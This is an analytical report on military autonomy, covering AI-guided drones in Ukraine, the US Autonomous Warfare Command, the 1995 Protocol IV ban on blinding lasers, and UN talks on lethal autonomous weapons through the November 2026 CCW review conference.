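| Choosing it | The pilot marks an object on the screen | Software chooses |
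| If the radio link fails | The drone keeps steering towards the marked object | The drone can go on searching |
| Under the US definition | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

The good evidence is about lock-on guidance, which automates a drone's final approach to its target. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that this automation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their target from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit without the automation and one or two with it. According to Bondar, people in Ukraine still chose the targets, and fully autonomous weapons remained a goal.

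Figures like these come largely from people who build or buy the drones, and they measure only how well a drone hits a target that someone has already marked. A drone that hits a marked tank three times out of four has shown that it can follow a shape on a screen, but not that it could tell a tank from a tractor without help.

Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones was small in 2024 and growing in 2025. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, out of nearly two million drones, or roughly one in 200. In July 2025 Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, so the kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. Other firms supplied similar modules, so the true share was probably higher.

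Claims that weapons select targets on their own are fewer and harder to check. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had made some attacks without human control, on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets with AI. Neither was a neutral source, since Saker was advertising its own product and the agency was describing an enemy's. The agency's account of the hardware is useful because its specialists could take captured drones apart, but circuit boards, like the wreckage in Libya, don't show whether a person chose the target.

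Weapons that select their own targets in Ukraine also do so differently from the Harpy. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, explained the difference in June 2019, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Programmers who specify a target's signature know what the weapon will attack, but a machine told to learn the signature itself acts on cues of its own. The Center cited a 2018 experiment in which researchers put small black and white stickers on stop signs, and image-recognition software failed to identify the signs 85 per cent of the time. Software has improved enormously since then, but an enemy will try harder to fool it than the researchers did.

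### Software and the date of fielding

A drone with lock-on guidance already has the camera, computer and steering it needs to select targets independently, so an army could add that ability with new software. The Center for Public Integrity made this point about American designs in 2019. In October 2018, for example, the Marine Corps tested about half a dozen crewless 35-foot boats off Virginia, built to carry machine guns and coordinate their movements. The new weapons of the period still required a person to approve any shot, but minor modifications would have removed that step.

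The review lag is harder to measure for these weapons. Phalanx was autonomous from the day the Navy installed it, but a drone may reach its unit as a semi-autonomous weapon and become autonomous a year later, without a new contract, new hardware or any change outsiders would notice. For a similar reason, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that President Trump's order to rewrite the Pentagon directive will matter only if the new text updates the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

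### Do loitering munitions weaken human control?

Bode and Watts, who had argued that air defence systems lowered the standard for human control, extended the argument in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They catalogued 24 loitering munitions and looked at their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They found three grounds for concern: operators' control over particular attacks was becoming less certain, armies were using the weapons against people and in towns, and some of the weapons had effects over a wide area. They wanted governments to agree on binding rules to keep people in control.

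Concern extends beyond weapons that are autonomous by the US definition. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament describes autonomous weapons as ones that can identify, track and strike "prespecified target profiles" within limits people have set. That description fits the Harpy. It would also cover some weapons whose makers call them remotely controlled, if software identifies the target and the operator only approves.

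Others have interpreted these weapons differently. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the large majority of loitering weapons were remotely controlled, and that armies seemed to prefer operator control against valuable targets, such as armoured vehicles, when a camera-equipped type offered the choice. Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that a rule covering weapons used for decades without serious complaint probably fails to identify what is new. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI would make weapons more discriminating and less likely to kill civilians.

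The Harop complicates both sides' arguments because it supports the claim that loitering munitions moved from attacking radars to attacking people, as Bode and Watts feared, but it attacked people with an operator in control. Bode and Watts's strongest point is that a person who approves a target proposed by software, from a poor video picture and with seconds before the signal drops, may satisfy a rule about human approval without having judged very much. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute. But lock-on guidance can help, because the pilot can mark the target earlier, while the picture is still clear, and need not make the final correction under jamming. Neither the catalogue nor the success rates can show whether pilots use that time to look more carefully.

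### The Pentagon's new command

US officers once distrusted LOCAAS, but the military's current leaders are in a hurry to field autonomous weapons. The administration requested $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than 240 times what the group had the year before. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to spread drones and robots through all the armed services. He said the military's buying process could not keep up with the pace of change in war (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, October 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

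The command's name suggests more autonomy than its plans describe. Vincent obtained the 30 November memo that sets out its mission of building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in bulk while "winning the cost exchange", or spending less than the enemy. Remotely piloted drones or drones with lock-on guidance could do that. But buying in bulk creates pressure to let drones select targets themselves, because a force with many more drones than pilots must either leave some on the ground or let them fly and fight with less supervision.

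The memo sets a short timetable. Project Agincourt, the team building the command, was to consult Congress about the command's legal powers by the end of December 2026 and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo says that if lawmakers don't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". None of the milestones Vincent reports deals with who selects targets. The senior review and the directive still govern that question, and the directive's overdue revision could change the rules before the command has its first weapons.

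## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

Loitering munitions had been in service for about 20 years before any government wrote a policy on autonomy in weapons. By contrast, the parties to the CCW, deciding by consensus as they still do, banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any army had adopted them on a large scale. Prototypes already existed, however, and a Chinese company had a model for sale.

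| Date | Weapons | Talks and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | | Sweden first proposes a ban |
| 1975–76 | US Army signs contracts for lasers on attack helicopters | |
| Early 1980s | Britain puts a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships | |
| 1986 | | Sweden and Switzerland fail to win support at a Red Cross conference |
| 1988 | | US Army lawyers find blinding lasers lawful |
| 1989–91 | US sends two Stingray vehicle-mounted lasers to the Gulf War, unused | Red Cross holds four expert meetings |
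| Spring 1995 | China's Norinco offers the ZM-87 for sale | |
| 31 August 1995 | Pentagon orders 50 laser rifles | |
| 1 September 1995 | | Pentagon renounces lasers designed to blind |
| 5 October 1995 | Pentagon stops the laser rifle | Delegates in Vienna settle the wording |
| 13 October 1995 | | CCW parties adopt Protocol IV |
| 30 July 1998 | | Protocol IV enters into force |

### Science fiction and the law

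The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, which makes a laser beam about 100,000 times more intense there. Doctors cannot repair the resulting burn. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that Sweden wanted a ban as early as 1973. That was two years before the US Army signed its first contracts for such weapons.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought the idea was science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck 1996). Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took part in the negotiations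 and supported a ban.

In September 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer concluded that soldiers could lawfully aim lasers at an enemy's eyes. The ICRC later reprinted the opinion, *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). The lawyer reasoned that bullets and shell fragments also blind people and often kill them, so a laser was the more humane weapon. The lawyer also argued that any ban would be inconsistent, because a laser aimed at a tank could lawfully blind a soldier riding on it, but nobody could lawfully aim the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. The opinion also cited the failure of Sweden's proposals for a ban as evidence that the weapon was legal.

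In 1994 Army lawyers reviewed the new laser rifle and found that even a ban on weapons meant solely to blind would not affect it. The review was on time in this case, and it approved the weapon. The 1995 ban came from diplomats and campaigners, who asked whether the law should change.

### The Red Cross meetings

The ICRC held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. Engineers, eye doctors, psychologists, officers and lawyers considered whether armies were likely to make blinding lasers in quantity and what the weapons would do. The third meeting compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban repeatedly argued that being blinded was better than being killed. The ICRC argued that most wounded soldiers recover over time, but a soldier with a burned retina does not, and that no artificial device replaces sight. A writer at Just Security later disputed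 this, citing rapid progress in treating blindness, and warned that a ban tied to one technology can remain in force after the medical facts behind it have changed.

The last meeting included 37 officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding lasers, but most favoured adding a protocol to the CCW. They also estimated that if rich countries went ahead, their monopoly on the weapons would last 20 or 30 years at most. The ICRC later said that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. That forecast assumed mass production, since the American laser rifle cost at least $85,000.

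In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed until the terms also allowed new protocols, which created an opportunity for one on lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but under the consensus rule its objection was enough to block it.

### The United States changes its policy

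In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published the first public list of American laser weapon programmes. *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) listed at least ten, whereas a Pentagon official had told members of Congress two months earlier that there were two. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which clipped onto an M-16 rifle and drew its power from a backpack. The Army called it a device for disrupting enemy optics, but a laser aimed at binoculars damages the user's eyes rather than the binoculars, because the lenses gather the beam and pass it into the eye. The Army's review found that the weapon could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres).

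The Chinese company Norinco was more direct about its ZM-87, which it showed at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring. Norinco wrote in its leaflet that one major use was "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported that, according to the company's specifications, the 33-kilogram device could injure a naked eye at two to three kilometres. Doswald-Beck thought the two weapons helped the campaign because they showed indifferent governments that blinding lasers were about to become ordinary products.

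Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had also asked the administration to support a ban, and 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter on 31 July. By then the Pentagon had begun reviewing its laser policy. On 31 August it signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 laser rifles. The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them.

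Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had worded it to protect every existing programme. The policy covered only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye, so it seemed to leave the Army free to use lasers against people looking through binoculars or gunsights. The suspicion proved wrong about the laser rifle within five weeks. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme, and it announced this a week later, the day before the CCW parties adopted the ban.

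Officials gave different reasons for the cancellation. The Spokesman-Review reported in *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* that the Pentagon's spokesman said the weapon had little value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. The Army had already spent $23 million on it. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Optical warfare* that an Army manager blamed the "public stigma" of laser weapons. The explanations are compatible, because campaigners had forced senior officials to look at a weapon that few people in the Pentagon had paid attention to. Those officials found that few officers wanted it and that the Army had not written tactics for using it.

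### What the protocol forbids

Protocol IV bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It also bars states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

| Weapon or activity | Under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon for which permanent blinding is one combat function | Banned |
| Selling or giving such a weapon to anyone | Banned |
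| Developing, making or stockpiling one | Not covered |
| Rangefinders and target designators that blind someone by accident | Allowed, with feasible precautions |
| Lasers that jam cameras and other sensors | Allowed, with feasible precautions |
| Lasers aimed at a person using binoculars | Disputed |
| Dazzlers, which blind temporarily | Allowed |
| Lasers that destroy equipment or kill | Allowed |

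The scope of the ban depended on the word "specifically". The American delegation took it to include weapons for which blinding was one of several functions, while the French took it to include only weapons with no other function. At the ICRC's urging, delegates wrote the American reading into the text, which covers weapons that have blinding as their "sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

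The exceptions were harder to agree on. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the beams could injure anyone who looked into them. Britain and the United States feared that a general ban on blinding people would expose their soldiers to war crimes charges. Britain said such a ban would force it to restrict ordinary rangefinders, making other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding, not potential war criminals, but most of the compromise favoured the British and American side. The protocol puts the duty on states, which must train their forces and take precautions, and it exempts blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use.

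A few states worked out this wording in private on the evening of 3 October and presented it as the only possible version. Fifteen governments said afterwards that they had wanted something stricter. Ten had asked for a ban on production, but four objected that it would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The protocol has no system for checking compliance.

Without the exceptions, Britain, France or the United States would probably have blocked consensus on the text. All three could accept a rule that left their working lasers alone. The protocol left some doubt about whether it banned blinding a person through binoculars. Doswald-Beck argued that such blinding is deliberate and therefore cannot be a side effect, but the protocol also exempts "laser systems used against optical equipment". The Pentagon's cancellation of the laser rifle did more to settle the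 matter than the text did.

The conference adopted the laser protocol after four half-day meetings on it. It needed two more sessions in 1996 to finish its main task, revising the landmine rules. Armies had relied on mines for decades but did not yet rely on blinding lasers.

### How well the ban has held

The protocol had 109 parties by 2024. The United States did not join until 2009, but it promised from the start to comply. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but seemed to be turning others into dazzlers, which are meant to blind only temporarily. Dazzlers can still cause permanent injury because, as Doswald-Beck noted, a laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

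Most later accusations have been about dazzlers. In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship shone a green laser at the Philippine coast guard vessel Malapascua. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs said in *PH Protests CN Coast Guard Use of Military Grade Laser* that the beam temporarily blinded crew members. China said its crew had used a handheld speed detector and a pointer and had hurt nobody. SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook*, a guide to coercion at sea, lists Chinese use of dazzlers against American and Australian aircraft since at least 2018. In November 2025 Britain accused the Russian spy ship Yantar of directing lasers at Royal Air Force pilots monitoring it, Reuters reported in *UK Says 'Military Options Ready' as Russian ship Uses Lasers* (2025).

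Some commentators call such acts breaches. VERA Files, a Philippine news site, argued in *China outlaws of the sea* that the protocol prohibits blinding as a method of warfare. The ICRC proposed that wording in 1994, but governments rejected it. The protocol covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, and the negotiators meant it to apply in armed conflicts. They left out Austria's proposal to cover peacetime as well. These incidents are dangerous, especially for pilots, but they fall outside the ban unless someone shows that the lasers were built to cause permanent blindness and were used in an armed conflict.

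The ban has probably been easy to keep partly because it did not restrict other laser technology. Some armies now use high-powered lasers against drones (Chapple, *Magic Bullet?*). In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone it had misidentified, according to *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026).

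Blinding lasers may have reached at least one military unit before the ban. Doswald-Beck counted the sight on British warships as a blinding laser that Britain had deployed and later withdrawn, but the British government said it dazzled people only temporarily. If Doswald-Beck was right, the ban came more than ten years after the first deployment, though still before any known widespread use.

### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

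Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want governments to act preemptively, as they did with blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic made this case to CCW delegates in November 2015 in *Precedent for Preemption*. They argued that both weapons offend public conscience, threaten civilians, and would spread to governments and armed groups with little respect for the law. They noted that states disagreed in 1995 about whether blinding lasers were already illegal, but still agreed that a specific rule would be clearer. They also argued that the ban had not held back useful lasers, so a ban on autonomous weapons need not hold back self-driving cars.

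The campaigners conceded that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon and would not have changed war very much, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. They thought this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

Later that month the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied that the same difference makes a ban less likely. The greater stakes that are a reason to want a ban also give states a reason to refuse one. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) compared blinding lasers with autonomous weapons on a dozen features that have helped past bans succeed, and found that only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

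One difference is that states knew in 1995 what they were giving up, whereas nobody had agreed on what separates a "fully" autonomous weapon from those already in service. Crootof had criticised the lack of a coherent definition in an earlier article, *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015). The laser text was less clear than she suggests, given the dispute over the word "specifically" and the unresolved question of binoculars, but the negotiators could all recognise the weapon and were arguing about borderline cases. A breach would also leave evidence, because laser burns to the retina are distinctive. Army doctors identified two cases among American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. Drone wreckage, such as that in Libya, does not offer the same proof.

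Blinding lasers also differed from autonomous weapons such as Phalanx in their military value. In 1995, Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that blinding lasers had very limited military use, which supports Crootof on this point. By contrast, no navy would give up Phalanx for a treaty.

Armies also have substitutes for blinding lasers, including ordinary guns and dazzlers, which American forces used in Iraq. Crootof called it "morally bizarre" to allow lasers that kill while banning those that blind, but banning only the latter left armies with other ways to do the same job. Whether autonomous weapons have substitutes depends on the task. Fibre-optic cables and lock-on guidance give Ukrainian drone units a partial substitute for software that picks targets, while a ship under missile attack has none.

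The campaigners' case also depended on autonomous weapons not existing yet, but by the US definition they had been in service since the 1980s. Unlike the laser ban, a 2015 ban on the whole class would have required armies to give up weapons they relied on. A rule against one recognisable kind that few armies yet use, such as weapons that select people as targets, would be more like the laser ban.

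Crootof still recommended a new framework treaty on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and the spread of the weapons. Failing that, she agreed with the campaigners that the CCW's member states should set up a formal group of experts.

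## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The CCW's members settled the ban on blinding lasers in four half-day meetings, but they have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013 and have not yet agreed to negotiate a binding rule.

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur on unlawful killings, brought the subject to the United Nations in April 2013 with a report to its Human Rights Council on robots that could choose whom to kill. He shared the campaigners' doubts that such robots could follow the laws of war, and their fear that the robots would make governments more willing to go to war. He also argued that a machine, however good its software, should not have the power of life and death over people, because it has no morality and no life to lose.

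Heyns asked every government to declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using these weapons until states had agreed on a framework for them. This was milder than the permanent ban Human Rights Watch wanted, but no state developing the weapons agreed to it. When the Council discussed the report in May, Britain replied that existing law was sufficient. Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban.

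Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36 and several other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Some of the founders had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) after talks inside it disappointed them. Even so, the campaign welcomed the CCW's decision on 15 November 2013 to hold four days of informal talks the following May. No government blocked the decision, probably because agreeing to talk didn't commit any of them to anything.

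The CCW deals with armed conflict, so after the talks moved there, police use of such weapons, which also worried Heyns, largely dropped out of the discussion. The move also gave every military power a veto over the result.

### From discussion to a draft

A mandate is the parties' instruction to a group of diplomats about what to work on and for how long. The wording changed slowly.

| Decision | Task | Time allowed |
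|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology | Informal meetings in 2014, then again in 2015 and 2016 |
| December 2016 | Explore possible recommendations | Formal expert group from 2017, renewed regularly |
| December 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Ten days in 2022 |
| November 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Until the end of 2026 |
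| November 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 2027 and 2028 |

At the informal meetings, scientists, lawyers and officers gave talks and governments responded. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2016 to build on these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists largely of diplomats. Every party can join, and the group adopts its reports by consensus. It had to cancel its first session, planned for August 2017, because some governments had not paid their dues, and met that November instead.

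In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States should review new weapons, consider the danger that terrorists might acquire them, and avoid treating the machines as human. The principles are not binding, and they leave open how much control a person must have, an omission that reflected a real dispute. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, described how the two countries had objected even to references to human control in an outcome document.

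Supporters of a treaty hoped that the review conference of December 2021 would let the group start negotiating one. The conference instead gave the group ten more days of meetings. Stop Killer Robots complained that after eight years of discussion this fell "shockingly short of the outcome the world needs".

The 2023 mandate was more specific, asking for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that let some delegations expect a treaty and others a set of voluntary guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called it "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing to UN members (Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). In August 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as delegations commented on it.

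The draft made progress on the definition, which had held up the talks for years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is close to the American definition and much broader than those Britain and China once favoured, so it covers existing weapons. However, the delegations also recorded that no part of the text was agreed until all of it was. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that no state had to adopt the final version.

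Russia was meanwhile making it hard for the parties to meet. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that in November 2024 Russia would accept the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so delegates had to proceed informally. The following year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and delegations skipped the general debate.

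On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report, a set of recommendations to a later conference. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* oversold it as the first global accord on autonomous weapons, with a definition and a statement that meaningful human control is necessary. Campaigners objected that the report did not deal with weapons designed to strike people. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called it "significantly watered down", but also noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

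### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier one that would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the design and use of all others. They disagree about which weapons to ban.

The Red Cross told SWI swissinfo.ch that it would ban weapons whose effects people cannot predict and control, such as those that learn on their own, and weapons that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it has proposed limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the presence of civilians. These rules would allow the Phalanx and the Harpy to stay in service but would ban a gun that fires automatically at anyone who crosses a fence.

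Switzerland has proposed a narrower ban. In SWI swissinfo.ch's *‘We don’t want killer robots’*, Reto Wollenmann of the Swiss foreign ministry said his government wanted to ban weapons that cannot meet the requirements of humanitarian law. The automatic gun might still be allowed if it could recognise people who were wounded or surrendering. Because weapons that fail this test are already illegal to use, the proposal is easier for military powers to accept but adds less to the law.

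Opponents of a treaty reason much as Schmitt did in 2013. They argue that commanders already have legal duties to protect civilians, so anyone who sends an autonomous weapon where those duties cannot be met is already breaking the law. On this view, a treaty would either repeat the existing rules or go beyond them, and stricter rules might prohibit weapons that would have spared civilians. In 2023 the United States and six allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, submitted draft articles that set out what they thought existing law required.

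Supporters reply that governments wrote these duties for people making decisions, and that the law does not specify how far in advance a person may decide. One army may require its operators to look at each target while another lets a drone search a district for three hours, and both can claim to obey the law. National weapons reviews cannot settle this, since few states are known to conduct them and fewer publish the results. Agreed limits on time, area and targets would settle at least part of it, but would not restrain governments that break the existing rules and would break new ones too.

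### Who wants what

Governments' positions mostly follow their military interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama have led the recent push for a protocol, and none of them is among the seven states that observers believe are developing autonomous weapons. They would give up little under a ban, and it might keep cheap weapons away from their neighbours and from armed groups. Pakistan wants a ban partly because it faces India, which has a larger army and more money for new weapons. India has opposed a binding treaty as premature.

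The United States prefers voluntary guidelines that let each army decide what level of human judgment is appropriate, as the Pentagon's directive does. Russia argues that existing law is enough. In a 2024 paper, it also insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to the legal news site JURIST. Its war in Ukraine gives it another reason to avoid limits, since drones that no longer need a radio link are hard to jam.

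Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Several have obvious reasons. Israel makes the Harpy and the Harop, Turkey makes the Kargu-2, and South Korea faces a much larger army across its northern border. France and Germany sought a compromise. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

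China is harder to classify because it has supported a ban on use but defined the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban would affect almost nothing. A count of countries in favour of a ban is therefore of little use unless it also records which weapons each country would ban.

### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. As that deadline approached, the seven states leading the push proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) reported both timetables in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, written for Lex International,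 a group that campaigns for a treaty.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegations continued the talks informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule allowed a single state to block one.

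*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) uses successive drafts to show how consensus bargaining weakens a text. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the text offered a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol. The next version kept the instrument but dropped the presumption that it would be a protocol.

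At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Treaty supporters had already given up on a commitment to make the instrument legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the draft contained neither phrase. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, further concessions on the legal form would not have secured Russia's agreement.

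The final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties will decide only afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty accepted this because they feared leaving with nothing.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ministry said the result showed that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, and that the consensus rule had made a mandate for a binding instrument impossible for now (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). The Red Cross, however, regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Stop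 Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The Swiss have a point about the wording, since the parties have moved from elements of an instrument to an instrument, and they have a date. But "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, which led to nothing binding, and in 2028 Russia or the United States can still refuse to make the text a protocol. Even if nobody refuses, a protocol enters into force only six months after twenty states accept it. The laser protocol took almost three years to enter into force. At that pace, a rule agreed in late 2028 would take effect in 2031, 51 years after the Navy introduced the Phalanx.

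### Assembly votes, a declaration and three summits

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In the first, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, it asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Russia and India voted against it, while the United States voted in favour. A year later, resolution 79/62 set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. These were open to all 193 members, including the states that have never joined the CCW, and could cover issues such as human rights and policing.

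On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, though the United States had supported the 2023 resolution. Three weeks later in Geneva, Russia's objection alone was enough to keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution did not require the instrument to be binding. The campaign's count of 98 is a better guide, though it includes states that were only open to the idea.

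In February 2023 the United States offered an alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not Russia or China. The endorsing governments promised to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly, and make sure they could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's directive, and the declaration spread American practice to other armies more quickly than a treaty could have. It has no means of checking compliance. An early version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed it before governments endorsed the final text in November 2023.

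The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which covers uses from logistics to targeting. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined. Voluntary pledges require little of governments, so states can make them quickly and a new government can drop them just as quickly.

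### What leaving the CCW can achieve

Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. There are two precedents.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment in the CCW | May 1996: tighter rules, but no ban | November 2006: no agreement to negotiate a ban |
| Who led the way out | Canada | Norway |
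| Treaty text adopted | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Outside the treaty | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six |

Both groups set a deadline, invited states that already wanted a ban, and allowed a vote if consensus failed. In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and left when the other delegations refused. The resulting treaties ban production and stockpiling as well as use, which makes them much stricter than anything the CCW has produced on either weapon.

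Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The mine and cluster munition treaties also influenced some states and companies outside them. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but it stopped making anti-personnel mines and has hardly used any since 1991. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing the political climate as one reason. A treaty can make a weapon harder to sell and more embarrassing to use even where it has no legal force.

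These effects were weakest where a state felt threatened. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence over states that don't join than the treaties on mines and cluster munitions do. Mines and cluster bomblets leave victims and unexploded remains that anyone can photograph, but no one has proved that an autonomous weapon selected a person to attack, even in the case of the Kargu-2. Armies also had substitutes for mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, whereas navies have none for automatic missile defence. A treaty that banned only weapons that target people would still allow missile defence, so more states might join it.

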